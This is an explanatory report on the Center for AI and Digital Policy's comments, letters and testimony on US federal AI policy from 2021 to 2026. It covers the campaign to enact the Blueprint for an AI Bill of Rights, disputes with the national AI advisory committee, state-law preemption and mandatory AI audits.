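# The Center for AI and Digital Policy's comments and testimony on US federal AI policy

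## CAIDP, the bodies it addresses and what a comment can do

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) is a non-profit organisation in Washington, DC, that advises governments on artificial intelligence and trains people to do the same. Since 2021 it has regularly sent letters, comments and testimony to US agencies and Congress, in which it makes three recurring demands. It wants Congress to enact the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House paper from October 2022. It also wants mandatory assessments and audits of AI systems instead of voluntary frameworks, and binding rules on how federal agencies use AI.

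CAIDP began in July 2020 as a project of the Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP)*, and gained charity status in December 2021. Its stated goal is a society that is "more fair, more just, and more accountable", based on fundamental rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. Its donors include the Omidyar Network, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the security writer Bruce Schneier, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell sits on its board. CAIDP publishes *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, an annual country-by-country review of AI policy, and often quotes the review's assessment of the United States in its filings.

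Marc Rotenberg and Merve Hickok signed most of the letters discussed here, sometimes with a board member or research assistants. According to his Georgetown Law biography, Rotenberg co-founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and open-government group, and later founded CAIDP. In 2022 he was CAIDP's president and Hickok was its chair. CAIDP's *Spring 2026 Research Group* lists Hickok as president and policy director, Rotenberg as executive director and Christabel Randolph as associate director. It also lists a separate Legal Group for US law.

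In the executive branch, CAIDP writes mainly to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which produced the Blueprint; the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which instructs agencies on their use of AI; and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that ran an inquiry into AI accountability in 2023. It has also argued at length with the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that Congress created to advise the President.

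### The four texts CAIDP cites

CAIDP usually cites an international text and asks the United States to live up to it, and seldom argues from first principles.

- The Universal Guidelines for AI (2018) are a civil-society charter. Under them an institution should deploy an AI system only after adequately evaluating its purpose, benefits and risks, and secret profiling and social credit scores are off limits. By the count in CAIDP's *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* (2022), more than 300 experts and 60 organisations endorsed them.
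- The OECD AI Principles (2019) come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly wealthy democracies. The United States endorsed them. They call for fairness, transparency and accountability, and they are not binding.
- The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) is also non-binding. CAIDP cites it for impact assessment, meaning a documented study of whom a system may harm and how. The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the other states adopted it.
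- The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on September 5, 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States signed that day, but only ratification would bind it, and CAIDP asked for that in 2025.

Rotenberg helped draft two of these: the OECD principles, according to the American Law Institute's *Marc Rotenberg* page, and the Universal Guidelines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Marc Rotenberg*. CAIDP tends to cite the two side by side, although the Universal Guidelines bind no government and only the OECD principles count as a US commitment.

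### What each kind of filing obliges the recipient to do

Most of CAIDP's agency filings answer a request for comment or a request for information, a published notice in which an agency asks the public for views. Such a notice does not have to lead to a rule, and the agency chooses what to take from the comments. They can still inform policy, as when OSTP used responses to its 2021 request on biometric technologies to prepare the Blueprint.

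Congress has even more freedom, since neither testimony nor a statement for the record obliges anyone to reply or legislate. When a committee invites a witness, as a House committee invited Hickok in March 2023, its members hear the testimony and can ask questions. A statement for the record is a written submission from someone who need not appear, and the committee decides whether to print it. Similarly, a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, does not compel action, because the FTC chooses its own cases. CAIDP (2022) objected in a letter to NAIAC that the commission had failed to act on several pending complaints about commercial AI.

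The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs federal advisory committees. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service report by Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), explains that these committees exist to let experts and affected parties exchange ideas and to give the government recommendations. Under the Act, a committee must keep detailed minutes and open its papers to inspection. The public may attend meetings and file statements, but the committee need not answer those statements. After a presidential advisory committee reports, the President or a delegate has one year to tell Congress what he proposes to do about its recommendations or why he will do nothing. That duty does not cover statements the public sent to the committee.

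The Freedom of Information Act imposes the firmest duty. An agency normally has 20 working days to decide on a records request and may withhold material only under nine exemptions, and a requester can sue. In practice, agencies treat the time limit loosely. The journalist Todd Feathers, in *OSTP RFI biometric tech comments*, cited the 20-day limit when he asked OSTP for the biometrics comments it had already received, and OSTP first told him that it would publish all of them after the comment deadline.

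CAIDP also used this Act to request records from OSTP. On June 20, 2022, with the promised AI Bill of Rights overdue, it asked for all records on the Bill of Rights, on OSTP's use of AI to process information requests, and on the involvement of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, including contacts with OSTP staff whom his philanthropic venture had funded. CAIDP's *OSTP* page lists these requests. CAIDP followed up through the summer and took the matter to the federal ombudsman for such disputes. OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on October 4. CAIDP offers no evidence that its request hastened the release, though the timing is suggestive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the Blueprint, said in *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* that it had filed six requests of its own under the Act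 since the release.

### Is a commenter entitled to a "reasoned response"?

CAIDP tells the public to expect more than this. CAIDP's *NTIA Request for Comment*, a guide to the 2023 accountability inquiry, advised commenters that the agency might disagree with them but that they were "entitled to a 'reasoned response'". Two years later, CAIDP's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, a guide to an OSTP consultation, repeated the advice almost word for word. CAIDP's *Public Voice*, its running list of consultations, uses softer wording, saying that agencies "should provide" such a response.

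An agency has a legal duty to respond to significant comments only when it is making a rule with the force of law. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 ordinarily requires the agency to publish the proposal, consider the comments and explain the basis of the final rule. The Supreme Court restated the duty to consider and respond to significant comments in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). A court can throw out a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The agency usually responds to comments by subject in the text that accompanies the rule, rather than answering each commenter, and it may not mention a submission that raised nothing significant.

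This duty does not apply to a request for information, which contains no proposed rule. It does not apply to most guidance either, because the Act exempts interpretive rules, general statements of policy, and matters of agency management and contracts from the comment procedure. Another statute can add a duty to consult, and CAIDP contends that one did so for OMB's guidance on AI.

In a September 2025 request for information on rules that hinder AI, OSTP told the public that it "will not respond to individual submissions" and that a submission would create no binding commitment (Federal Register, 2025). It received 793 comments. For the earlier Action Plan consultation, CAIDP had promised commenters a reasoned response, but OSTP promised only to consider comments.

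So CAIDP's advice misstated the law for both of the consultations it was attached to, though it is easy to defend as a standard of good conduct, which is how *Public Voice* presents it. People who want a legal right to an answer can do better by petitioning an agency for a rule, since an agency that refuses must briefly give its grounds.

### The dispute with NAIAC

Public participation is itself one of CAIDP's demands, and CAIDP pressed NAIAC hardest on it. On September 26, 2022, the committee announced a meeting for October 12–13 and took written comments until October 5. CAIDP replied on October 4 that a week was "simply not enough" to publicise the opportunity and write meaningful comments. It asked for the agenda in advance and for a chance to comment on the committee's draft report to the President. It also welcomed the new Blueprint in the same letter.

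Its next letter, of October 28, was much sharper. CAIDP now accused NAIAC of failing to comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act and asked for a formal response by November 11. The excerpts in CAIDP's *National AI Advisory Committee (US)* contain four demands:

- post all documents prepared for or given to members;
- give the public a meaningful part in the work;
- set up the subcommittee on AI and law enforcement that Congress had required;
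- justify hiring a contractor to write the report, or have the members write it.

On the same day CAIDP asked the Commerce Department for the committee's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The department agreed to expedite the request, but by November 16, according to CAIDP's *Transparency Project* (2022), NAIAC had not responded on its compliance with the law. CAIDP (2023) wrote again on March 3, 2023, to say that "those concerns remain", in a letter that also urged action on the Blueprint and on OMB's overdue rules. This time it held up a sister body as an example. The task force on a national AI research resource had published an interim report, taken comments on it for five weeks, received 24 responses and held a public listening session. Even the National Security Commission on AI, CAIDP added, had sought comments on its report, though it had broken the same Act for much of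 its life. (A federal judge ruled in 2020, in a suit by EPIC, that the Act covered that commission.)

There is no known public reply from NAIAC to these letters, so its position has to be inferred from the law and related documents. Some of the complaints are stronger than others.

The short comment period was poor practice but probably not a breach. Federal rules called for at least 15 days' notice of a meeting, and NAIAC gave 16. There was no minimum period for comments. The complaint about documents is stronger, because papers that a committee receives or prepares, including drafts, must be open to inspection. But the provision CAIDP quotes requires them to be available "at a single location" in the committee's or agency's offices, which is not quite a duty to post them online.

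In July 2022 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that supported the committee, announced a contract without competition for the Institute for Defense Analyses. The institute was to do research, summarise meetings and draft reports "that include the advice and recommendations" on the committee's statutory duties. This went well beyond taking minutes, but the drafts were to draw on members' input and needed the committee's approval, and an optional task had the contractor help draft a request for public comment. CAIDP had reason to ask for an explanation, but it did not show that the arrangement was unlawful.

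CAIDP's strongest point concerned the missing subcommittee. The 2020 statute says the chair "shall establish" one to advise on bias and facial recognition, data security, police adoption of AI, and legal standards. The Commerce Department invited nominations in September 2021, but more than a year later CAIDP could find no sign that the subcommittee existed.

After CAIDP's October 28 letter, NAIAC posted the four comments from its October meeting, but those from its spring meeting were still missing. In June 2023 the committee heard from more than two dozen invited groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and several trade unions. This outside input came a month after the committee had delivered its first report. The names of the law-enforcement subcommittee's members appeared on its website during 2023. By August of that year CAIDP still saw no account of their work,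 but FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory exclusions* later reported that they had voted unanimously to tighten the guidance on which AI uses police agencies may leave off their public lists. CAIDP's letter may have prompted NAIAC to post the October comments, but only the sequence of dates connects it to the other changes.

### Main US filings, 2021–2026

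The table is based on CAIDP's list of its statements, with additions from its letters and two corrections. The list dates Hickok's House testimony to 2022, but the correct date is March 8, 2023, as given on CAIDP's home page. The list also gives February 2025 as the date of a statement to the Senate Finance Committee, but the entry appears among items from 2024, and the committee held the hearing in February 2024. The last statement to a federal body on the list is from June 2025. The July 2026 brief is an amicus brief, an argument to a court from someone who is not a party to the case.

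| Date | Recipient | Kind of filing | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 26, 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | Comment | Draft final report |
| Mar 25, 2021 | House Armed Services Committee | Statement for the record | US AI policy |
| Oct 19, 2021 | OMB | Statement | Rules for agencies' use of AI |
| Mar 4, 2022 | OSTP | Response to request for information | National AI research plan |
| May 18, 2022 | OSTP | Open letter | AI Bill of Rights |
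| Jun 20, 2022 | OSTP | Freedom-of-information request | Delay of the AI Bill of Rights |
| Oct 4, 2022 | NAIAC | Letter | Blueprint; public participation |
| Oct 28, 2022 | NAIAC and Commerce Department | Letter; freedom-of-information request | Advisory committee law |
| Dec 4, 2022 | Justice Department | Freedom-of-information request | US position on the Council of Europe treaty |
| Mar 3, 2023 | NAIAC | Letter | Report to the President |
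| Mar 8, 2023 | House committee | Invited testimony (Hickok) | Advances in AI |
| Apr 24, 2023 | OMB | Statement | Renewed call for AI rules |
| Jun 12, 2023 | NTIA | Response to request for comment | AI accountability |
| Jun 13, 2023 | Senate | Statement for the record | AI and human rights |
| Aug 31, 2023 | FTC | Complaint | Zoom's use of AI |
| Sep 27, 2023 | Senate Commerce Committee | Statement for the record | The FTC and CAIDP's complaint about OpenAI |
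| Sep 27, 2023 | Senate Rules Committee | Statement for the record | AI and elections |
| Jan 31, 2024 | Senate Banking Committee | Statement for the record | AI and housing |
| Feb 14, 2024 | Senate Finance Committee | Statement for the record | AI and health care |
| Apr 29, 2024 | OMB | Response to request for information | Government purchases of AI |
| Sep 25, 2024 | Senate | Statement for the record | Preparing workers for AI |
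| Mar 15, 2025 | OSTP | Response to request for information | AI Action Plan |
| May 13, 2025 | National Association of Attorneys General | Letter | Against federal displacement of state AI laws |
| Jun 5, 2025 | House Oversight Committee | Statement for the record | Federal government's use of AI |
| Jul 21, 2026 | Court | Amicus brief, with others | California's law on disclosure of AI training data |

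## The demand to turn the AI Bill of Rights into law

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights applies to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, such as software that ranks job applicants. In it OSTP set out five protections:

- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test a system before release and monitor it afterwards.
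- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination.** A system should not treat people worse because of race, sex, disability and similar traits.
- **Data privacy.** People should have a say in how others use data about them.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know that an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
- **Human alternatives.** People should be able to opt out, "where appropriate", and reach a person who can put problems right.

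The Blueprint is not law, and OSTP wrote in the document that it was not government policy. *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024), a study of the Blueprint's effects, quotes this disclaimer. A tenant rejected by a screening algorithm cannot sue under the Blueprint, and no agency can fine the landlord for ignoring it, although older laws on discrimination and credit reporting may still help.

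### CAIDP's campaign

The idea came from OSTP. In October 2021 its director, Eric Lander, and a deputy director, Alondra Nelson, argued in *Wired* that Americans needed a bill of rights for AI. They said the government could enforce it by refusing to buy software that failed to respect the rights, requiring its contractors to use compliant technology, or adopting new laws and regulations.

On May 18, 2022, with publication supposedly weeks away, CAIDP wrote to Nelson, who was by then running the office. It asked for concrete principles without qualifiers, a text that built on earlier frameworks, and a bipartisan approach. It offered the Universal Guidelines for AI as a model. To show that both parties had supported the cause, it cited commitments from President Trump's first term, including a 2019 executive order on AI and the US endorsement of the OECD principles. Fifteen organisations endorsed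 the letter, most of them advocacy groups and none a trade association. Well-known computer scientists such as Moshe Vardi and Eugene Spafford also endorsed it.

OSTP had not published the Blueprint by the end of May. In the autumn CAIDP drafted a second letter, to OSTP's incoming director, Arati Prabhakar. CAIDP wrote that OSTP had held six listening sessions and taken public comments but had then said nothing about next steps, while Americans faced opaque decisions about housing, jobs, credit and education. CAIDP was still collecting signatures when OSTP published the Blueprint on October 4.

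CAIDP welcomed the Blueprint the same day and called its five protections "Fair AI Practices". The name recalls the Fair Information Practices, which a government advisory committee proposed in 1973 and Congress largely wrote into the Privacy Act a year later. CAIDP wants the Blueprint to become law in roughly the same way. CAIDP did not get everything it had asked for in May, since "where appropriate" is the kind of qualifier it had warned against, but it did not mention this in its welcome.

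In its letter to NAIAC that week, CAIDP proposed the same three routes to enforcement as the *Wired* article, but strengthened the wording from "could refuse to buy" to "should not acquire or purchase". A new law must pass Congress but can bind any company. The executive branch can change its own purchasing rules much faster, but those affect only firms that sell to the government. The duty on contractors could also cover the tools they use themselves, such as hiring software. CAIDP also asked for impact assessments and independent evaluation, which became the core of its comments to NTIA in 2023.

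By March 3, 2023, CAIDP was asking NAIAC for "a strong recommendation for legislative implementation". It could now cite President Biden, who had called in the *Wall Street Journal* that January for bipartisan legislation to hold technology companies accountable for their algorithms.

### Hickok's testimony, March 2023

Five days later, CAIDP made its fullest case to Congress at a hearing of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology, titled "Advances in AI: Are We Ready For a Tech Revolution?" Hickok (2023) answered "no" in *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, saying that the country lacked the guardrails, laws, public education and government expertise to manage the changes under way.

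Most of her evidence was a list of harms. She described hiring tools that disadvantaged disabled applicants, health software that made inaccurate predictions for Black and brown patients, women who got less credit than men with the same assets, and police who arrested innocent people because of facial recognition. She gave no source for these cases. She did cite a Pew survey for the claim that Americans were "more concerned than excited" about AI, but her footnote quotes Pew's finding that 45% of adults were equally concerned and excited. The survey supports the weaker claim that unease about AI was widespread.

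Hickok asked Congress to:

- pass legislation to promote algorithmic transparency, limit bias and hold technology companies accountable;
- hold more hearings, and hear from people whom AI systems had wrongly identified or turned down;
- consider a new agency, for which she called a proposal by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, "a good starting point".

Hickok also mentioned technical experts who wanted an "Algorithmic Safety Bureau", and she urged OMB to issue its overdue rules for federal agencies. Her five-minute oral statement left out both the agency and the bureau. Neither version asked Congress to enact the Blueprint by name. She called it "a critical policy framework" and then asked more generally for legislation.

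The other witnesses were Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, Aleksander Mądry of MIT and Scott Crowder of IBM. In the hearing transcript, *Advances in AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2023), Mądry called regulation "a very important tool" but warned against rushing it, and wanted the government to begin by questioning companies about their aims. Schmidt thought platforms should have to publish how their algorithms work, but he criticized the European model, saying Europe would "lead in regulation and, therefore, not lead in anything else".

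CAIDP later wrote that the members "appeared to share" Hickok's assessment, and quoted the closing remarks of the two senior members. That claim is only partly right. Nancy Mace, the Republican chair, said she did not think "we are ready", but she promised further hearings, not a bill. Gerry Connolly, the senior Democrat, cited Hickok and Mądry when he said that there had to be "guidelines and guideposts", but he had said earlier that he "wouldn't bet the farm" on rapid federal regulation. Mace's opening statement called more firmly for "a clear legal framework" to hold companies accountable, but she revealed at the end that ChatGPT had written it.

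Hickok told the subcommittee that AI policy "should have bipartisan support", and argued that administrations of both parties had already called for trustworthy AI. CAIDP's page on the hearing lists her as the minority witness, chosen by the Democrats. Only two members questioned her, Stephen Lynch and Jimmy Gomez, both Democrats. Gomez asked what Congress could do about racial bias, and recalled a test in which software had matched about 28 members of Congress, including him, with people who had committed crimes. Hickok answered that guardrails had to start at the design stage. When he asked whether it was too late, she said "not at all". The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability lists written follow-up questions from Mace to each of the other three witnesses but none to Hickok.

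Her main Republican example was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Trump's Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, set principles for how federal agencies use AI, and a president can want the government's own systems to be trustworthy while still opposing rules for private companies.

### The Chamber of Commerce's objections

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) had set out the opposing case in a letter to Prabhakar within two weeks of the Blueprint's release. It complained first that OSTP had published only one request for information, which concerned biometrics rather than AI in general. The Chamber also found the definition of "automated system" so broad that companies could not tell what it covered, and feared that the definition would make agreement with allies harder.

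OSTP wanted outside evaluators, including journalists and third-party auditors, to have unfiltered access to systems. The Chamber objected on more practical grounds, calling this "pointless" while no concrete standards for auditing AI existed. It also argued that data privacy and AI were distinct issues and that OSTP had confused them.

In a later statement, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that calls to make the Blueprint mandatory would "significantly undermine" the country's ability to compete. It argued that because OSTP had defined the document as a white paper, agencies that applied it as policy would put American companies at a disadvantage and raise legal problems. The Chamber asked OSTP and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, for records on any use of the Blueprint in procurement.

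The procedural complaint is a reasonable objection to two of CAIDP's three routes. If agencies had refused to buy non-compliant software, they would have given a non-binding paper practical effect without asking the public about the whole document. CAIDP could not easily dismiss this, since it had thought a week too short for comments to NAIAC. But the complaint does not apply to legislation, because Congress can hold hearings and rewrite the definitions. The objection that the Blueprint is only a white paper does not count against legislation either. CAIDP wants a statute because the Blueprint is not binding.

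The audit objection was fair in 2022, though it can also be a reason to write standards. The privacy objection is the weakest, because companies train and run many AI systems on personal data. On competitiveness, the Chamber did not estimate the cost in either document.

### Did federal agencies follow the Blueprint?

The available evidence suggests that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had little effect on federal departments. Starting in October 2023, Lage and colleagues searched the public records of all 15 departments. Only five (Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs) had mentioned the Blueprint by name. Twelve had done something in line with at least one of its protections, but often they had started before the Blueprint came out or were following a different instruction. For example, the health department had issued its guide to trustworthy AI in September 2021,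 and Treasury appointed a responsible-AI official in December 2022 to comply with Trump's 2020 order.

The method would miss any influence that officials did not write down, and it left out independent agencies such as the FTC. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that interviews might reveal more. Still, the pattern supports CAIDP's view that voluntary principles change little, since departments responded more visibly to orders they had to obey. It also suggests that the Chamber's fear that agencies would treat the Blueprint as policy was exaggerated, at least for the first year.

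### From the Blueprint to individual bills

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, on safe and trustworthy AI, soon drew attention away from the Blueprint. CAIDP's letters increasingly backed whichever bills were advancing in Congress. In 2024 the group supported the American Privacy Rights Act, which would have turned part of the Blueprint's third protection into law. The bill failed. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, blamed Republican leaders and lobbying by large technology companies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said the main opponents of a national privacy standard were states defending their own laws.

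On November 19, 2024, CAIDP wrote to a Senate subcommittee that was holding a hearing on AI-enabled fraud. The letter, which is in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025), does not mention the Blueprint. CAIDP asked the senators to press the FTC to finish its investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about which CAIDP had complained in March 2023. It also asked them to pass four bills before the session ended:

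| Bill | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Required transparency reports and risk assessments, with enforcement against high-risk systems that did not comply |
| VET AI Act | Created a voluntary framework for outside audits |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Encouraged partnerships between government, companies and universities |
| CREATE AI Act | Set up shared national resources for AI research |

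Only the first bill comes close to what CAIDP had been asking for since 2022. In the same letter, CAIDP complained that committees had approved bills that funded the industry "with little or no accountability provisions". The last two bills on its own list fit that description reasonably well. CAIDP may have judged that a modest package with sponsors in both parties was the best it could get. Congress adjourned without passing any of the four, and on January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order.

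### The fight over state laws

With no federal statute, protections like those in the Blueprint had legal force mainly where states had enacted them. Some states required companies to disclose their use of AI, and others protected people when companies used it to deny them health care, housing or work. In May 2025 House Republicans added to the budget bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws. This was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

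CAIDP wrote to the National Association of Attorneys General on May 13 to oppose preemption. A week later, Rotenberg and others wrote to Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had approved the moratorium. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a May 19 coalition letter from civil-rights and consumer groups, also opposed the provision, calling it "sweeping".

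The House Committee on Energy and Commerce printed Rotenberg's letter in the record of its May 21 hearing, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the main case for preemption. He said that state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year and that a small company could not cope with hundreds of conflicting definitions and duties. He pointed out that Congress had used a moratorium in 1998 to stop discriminatory taxes on the internet, and argued that general laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer rights would still protect people. Sean Heather of the Chamber of Commerce added that even the European Union would not let its member states regulate AI separately.

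Obernolte, who had led a bipartisan House task force on AI, argued that large companies could afford to comply with a thousand laws while "two innovators in a garage" could not. He said nobody wanted the pause to last ten years, but a long one would get everyone to negotiate. He warned that if Congress waited, states would grow attached to their own rules and resist a national standard, as they had on privacy.

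The figure of 1,000 bills overstates the burden, because most bills never pass. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats that opposed preemption, counted about 100 measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the committee that roughly half of the proposed state legislation dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

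Thierer made a stronger argument when he cited Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, who had asked Congress to override an AI law he had signed himself. As passed in 2024, that law was probably the closest any state had come to the Blueprint. It included duties to prevent discrimination, notify people, explain adverse decisions, and offer human review where feasible. If the governor who signed it found it too complex, supporters of a national version need to answer that objection.

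The argument from existing law is harder to assess. Thierer relied on a 2023 statement in which federal regulators said that their powers already covered automated systems. CAIDP had cited the same statement in November 2024, when it complained that the FTC was not using those powers. General laws also tend to take effect after the harm is done. Kak described systems that had cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of benefit fraud. A fraud or discrimination statute may let such people sue, but it does not usually give them the right to be told that software made the decision or to reach a human who can reverse it.

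Many opponents of the moratorium also wanted a national law. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork of state rules was bad for business and consumers, but thought a moratorium would give Congress another reason not to act. Pallone pointed out that the task force's report had recommended studying preemption and precisely limiting any use of it. The committee had instead suspended state laws with no federal replacement ready, which is the best argument against its decision.

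The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and the final budget law did not include it. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reports that more than 260 state legislators had by then written to Congress to oppose it.

In *Matsui Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order*, Matsui (2025) opposed an attempt that November to revive the idea by putting a moratorium into the annual defence bill. In January 2026, a coalition asked Congress for a temporary, more targeted version in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026). By June, Trahan had joined Obernolte in drafting a bill to let the federal government preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Route Fifty's *Worries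 mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress has still not enacted the Blueprint or any other general AI law. It has acted on narrower harms. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which targets the publication of sexual images without consent, including AI-generated ones, passed the House 409 to 2.

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, the most capable models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended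 actions that affect third parties.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, which would partly meet Hickok's 2023 request for an agency. But they focus mainly on the danger from the most powerful systems, while the Blueprint also covers much simpler software that helps decide who gets a job, a flat or a loan. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

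## The demand for mandatory accountability instead of voluntary frameworks

CAIDP wants the law to require companies to test their AI systems, open them to outside audits and answer for the harm they cause. It made this demand in June 2023, when NTIA asked the public how to hold the makers and users of AI accountable.

### The NTIA inquiry

NTIA published a request for comment with 34 questions on April 13, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It asked which policies would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". Its model was the financial audit, which lets investors trust accounts they cannot check themselves.

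The questions dealt mainly with assessments, audits and certification. A company usually assesses its own system, while an audit is normally done by someone independent. In certification, an independent body states that a system meets criteria set in advance. NTIA noted that an audit can test whether a system does what its maker claims, whether it complies with the law, or whether it meets non-binding goals. The difference matters for CAIDP's argument because a system can do what its maker claims and still discriminate.

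The notice also listed measures others had proposed, from mandatory audits to cash prizes for finding flaws in AI systems. NTIA advises the President and has no general power to regulate AI, so it could not impose any of these measures and promised only a report.

NTIA received about 1,447 comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) records that around 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations or people writing on their behalf. Of the second group, 48% came from industry, 37% from advocacy groups and 15% from research bodies. Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), which NTIA had promised, adds that nearly half of the individuals were alarmed about AI companies' use of copyrighted work, which was not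 what NTIA had mainly asked about.

### CAIDP's six points

CAIDP replied on June 12, the last day for comments. In its own summary, CAIDP made six points:

1. Companies should not release unsafe AI products. President Biden, CAIDP noted, had said at least twice that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them.
2. Accountability must protect fundamental rights, democratic values and the rule of law.
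3. It must incorporate best practices from the Universal Guidelines for AI, the OECD AI Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation.
4. It should rest on mandatory impact assessments, audits and certification throughout a system's life, so that people can trace and contest what the system does.
5. It needs a basis in law. Without "clearly defined legal standards and enforceable remedies", CAIDP argued, accountability measures will have "no meaningful impact".
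6. The United States should support a comprehensive international treaty on AI that covers both government and business.

CAIDP had good reason to ask for both audits and legal standards. An auditor can report that a system turns down women more often than men, but the company can ignore the finding unless the law limits the gap and gives someone the power to act. A legal limit is also hard to enforce if nobody is required to examine the system.

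The international texts support mandatory accountability less than the Center suggests. In the passage NTIA quoted in its notice, UNESCO encourages governments to consider "forms of soft governance such as a certification mechanism", which is much weaker than compulsory certification. The OECD principle on accountability applies according to each party's role and the context. Both texts are compatible with mandatory audits, but neither rules out a voluntary system.

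### CAIDP and the NIST framework

The main voluntary system in the United States is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. NIST published it in January 2023. A US–EU document from December 2022, which NTIA quotes, describes the framework as "not a compliance mechanism". CAIDP told NTIA that a voluntary framework "does not set adequate and appropriate incentives for accountability", and suggested certification programmes under a federal AI law. CAIDP is not on NIST's list of commenters on the framework's first draft.

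CAIDP has also complained that US policy relies on technical standards at the expense of rights. Goodman partly supports this criticism. The organisations that write technical standards are reluctant to settle disputes about values, and may not be equipped to. They can explain how to measure a risk without setting the level at which it becomes unacceptable, so a company can follow the standard and still leave people exposed to serious harm.

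Some evidence also supports the complaint about incentives. Many developers voluntarily publish "model cards", short documents on what a model is for and how it performs. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model listed the percentage of training data from each source, such as 67% from CCNet, a collection of web text. For Llama 2, Meta disclosed only that it used a "new mix" of publicly available data that excluded data from its own products. OpenAI declined to describe how it had built the dataset for GPT-4. These cases concern disclosure, not safety testing, and the companies may have had commercial or legal reasons for caution. Still, they show how easily a company can cut back on a voluntary practice.

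### An illustrative example: a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It has trained the software on the records of successful employees, few of whom ever took a career break, so the software marks applicants down for breaks. An employer uses it on 400 men and 400 women who are equally qualified. The software shortlists 200 of the men (50%) but only 120 of the women (30%), because more of the women have taken time off to raise children. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

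Before release, a vendor that followed the NIST framework would consider whom the software might harm, compare the results for men and women, and fix the problem. But it could skip the comparison, or run it and sell the software anyway. Under CAIDP's regime, the vendor would have to complete an impact assessment and pass an outside audit. The auditor would divide the lower selection rate, 30%, by the higher one, 50%, and get 0.6. US regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. If the regime adopted that benchmark, the vendor would have to justify the gap or remove it before selling the software.

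The tool could also pass its first audit and go wrong later, when a new employer's applicants differ from the people in the training data. Goodman says the employer may not know what data the vendor used, and the vendor may not know how the employer uses the tool. NIST's framework recommends continued monitoring, and the Labor Department's disability office was working on a version to help employers include disabled applicants, but employers could ignore both. CAIDP would make checks mandatory for as long as the tool was in use, with records that let an applicant contest a decision.

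A woman rejected after software ranked the applicants could already sue, because employment discrimination law still applies. But she might never learn that software had ranked her, though New York City requires employers to tell applicants. She would also have trouble proving a pattern of discrimination without data on the other candidates. The NIST framework gives her no right to that notice or data. The rules CAIDP proposes would give her an audit trail to use as evidence, a legal standard to compare it with, and a remedy such as compensation or a fresh review.

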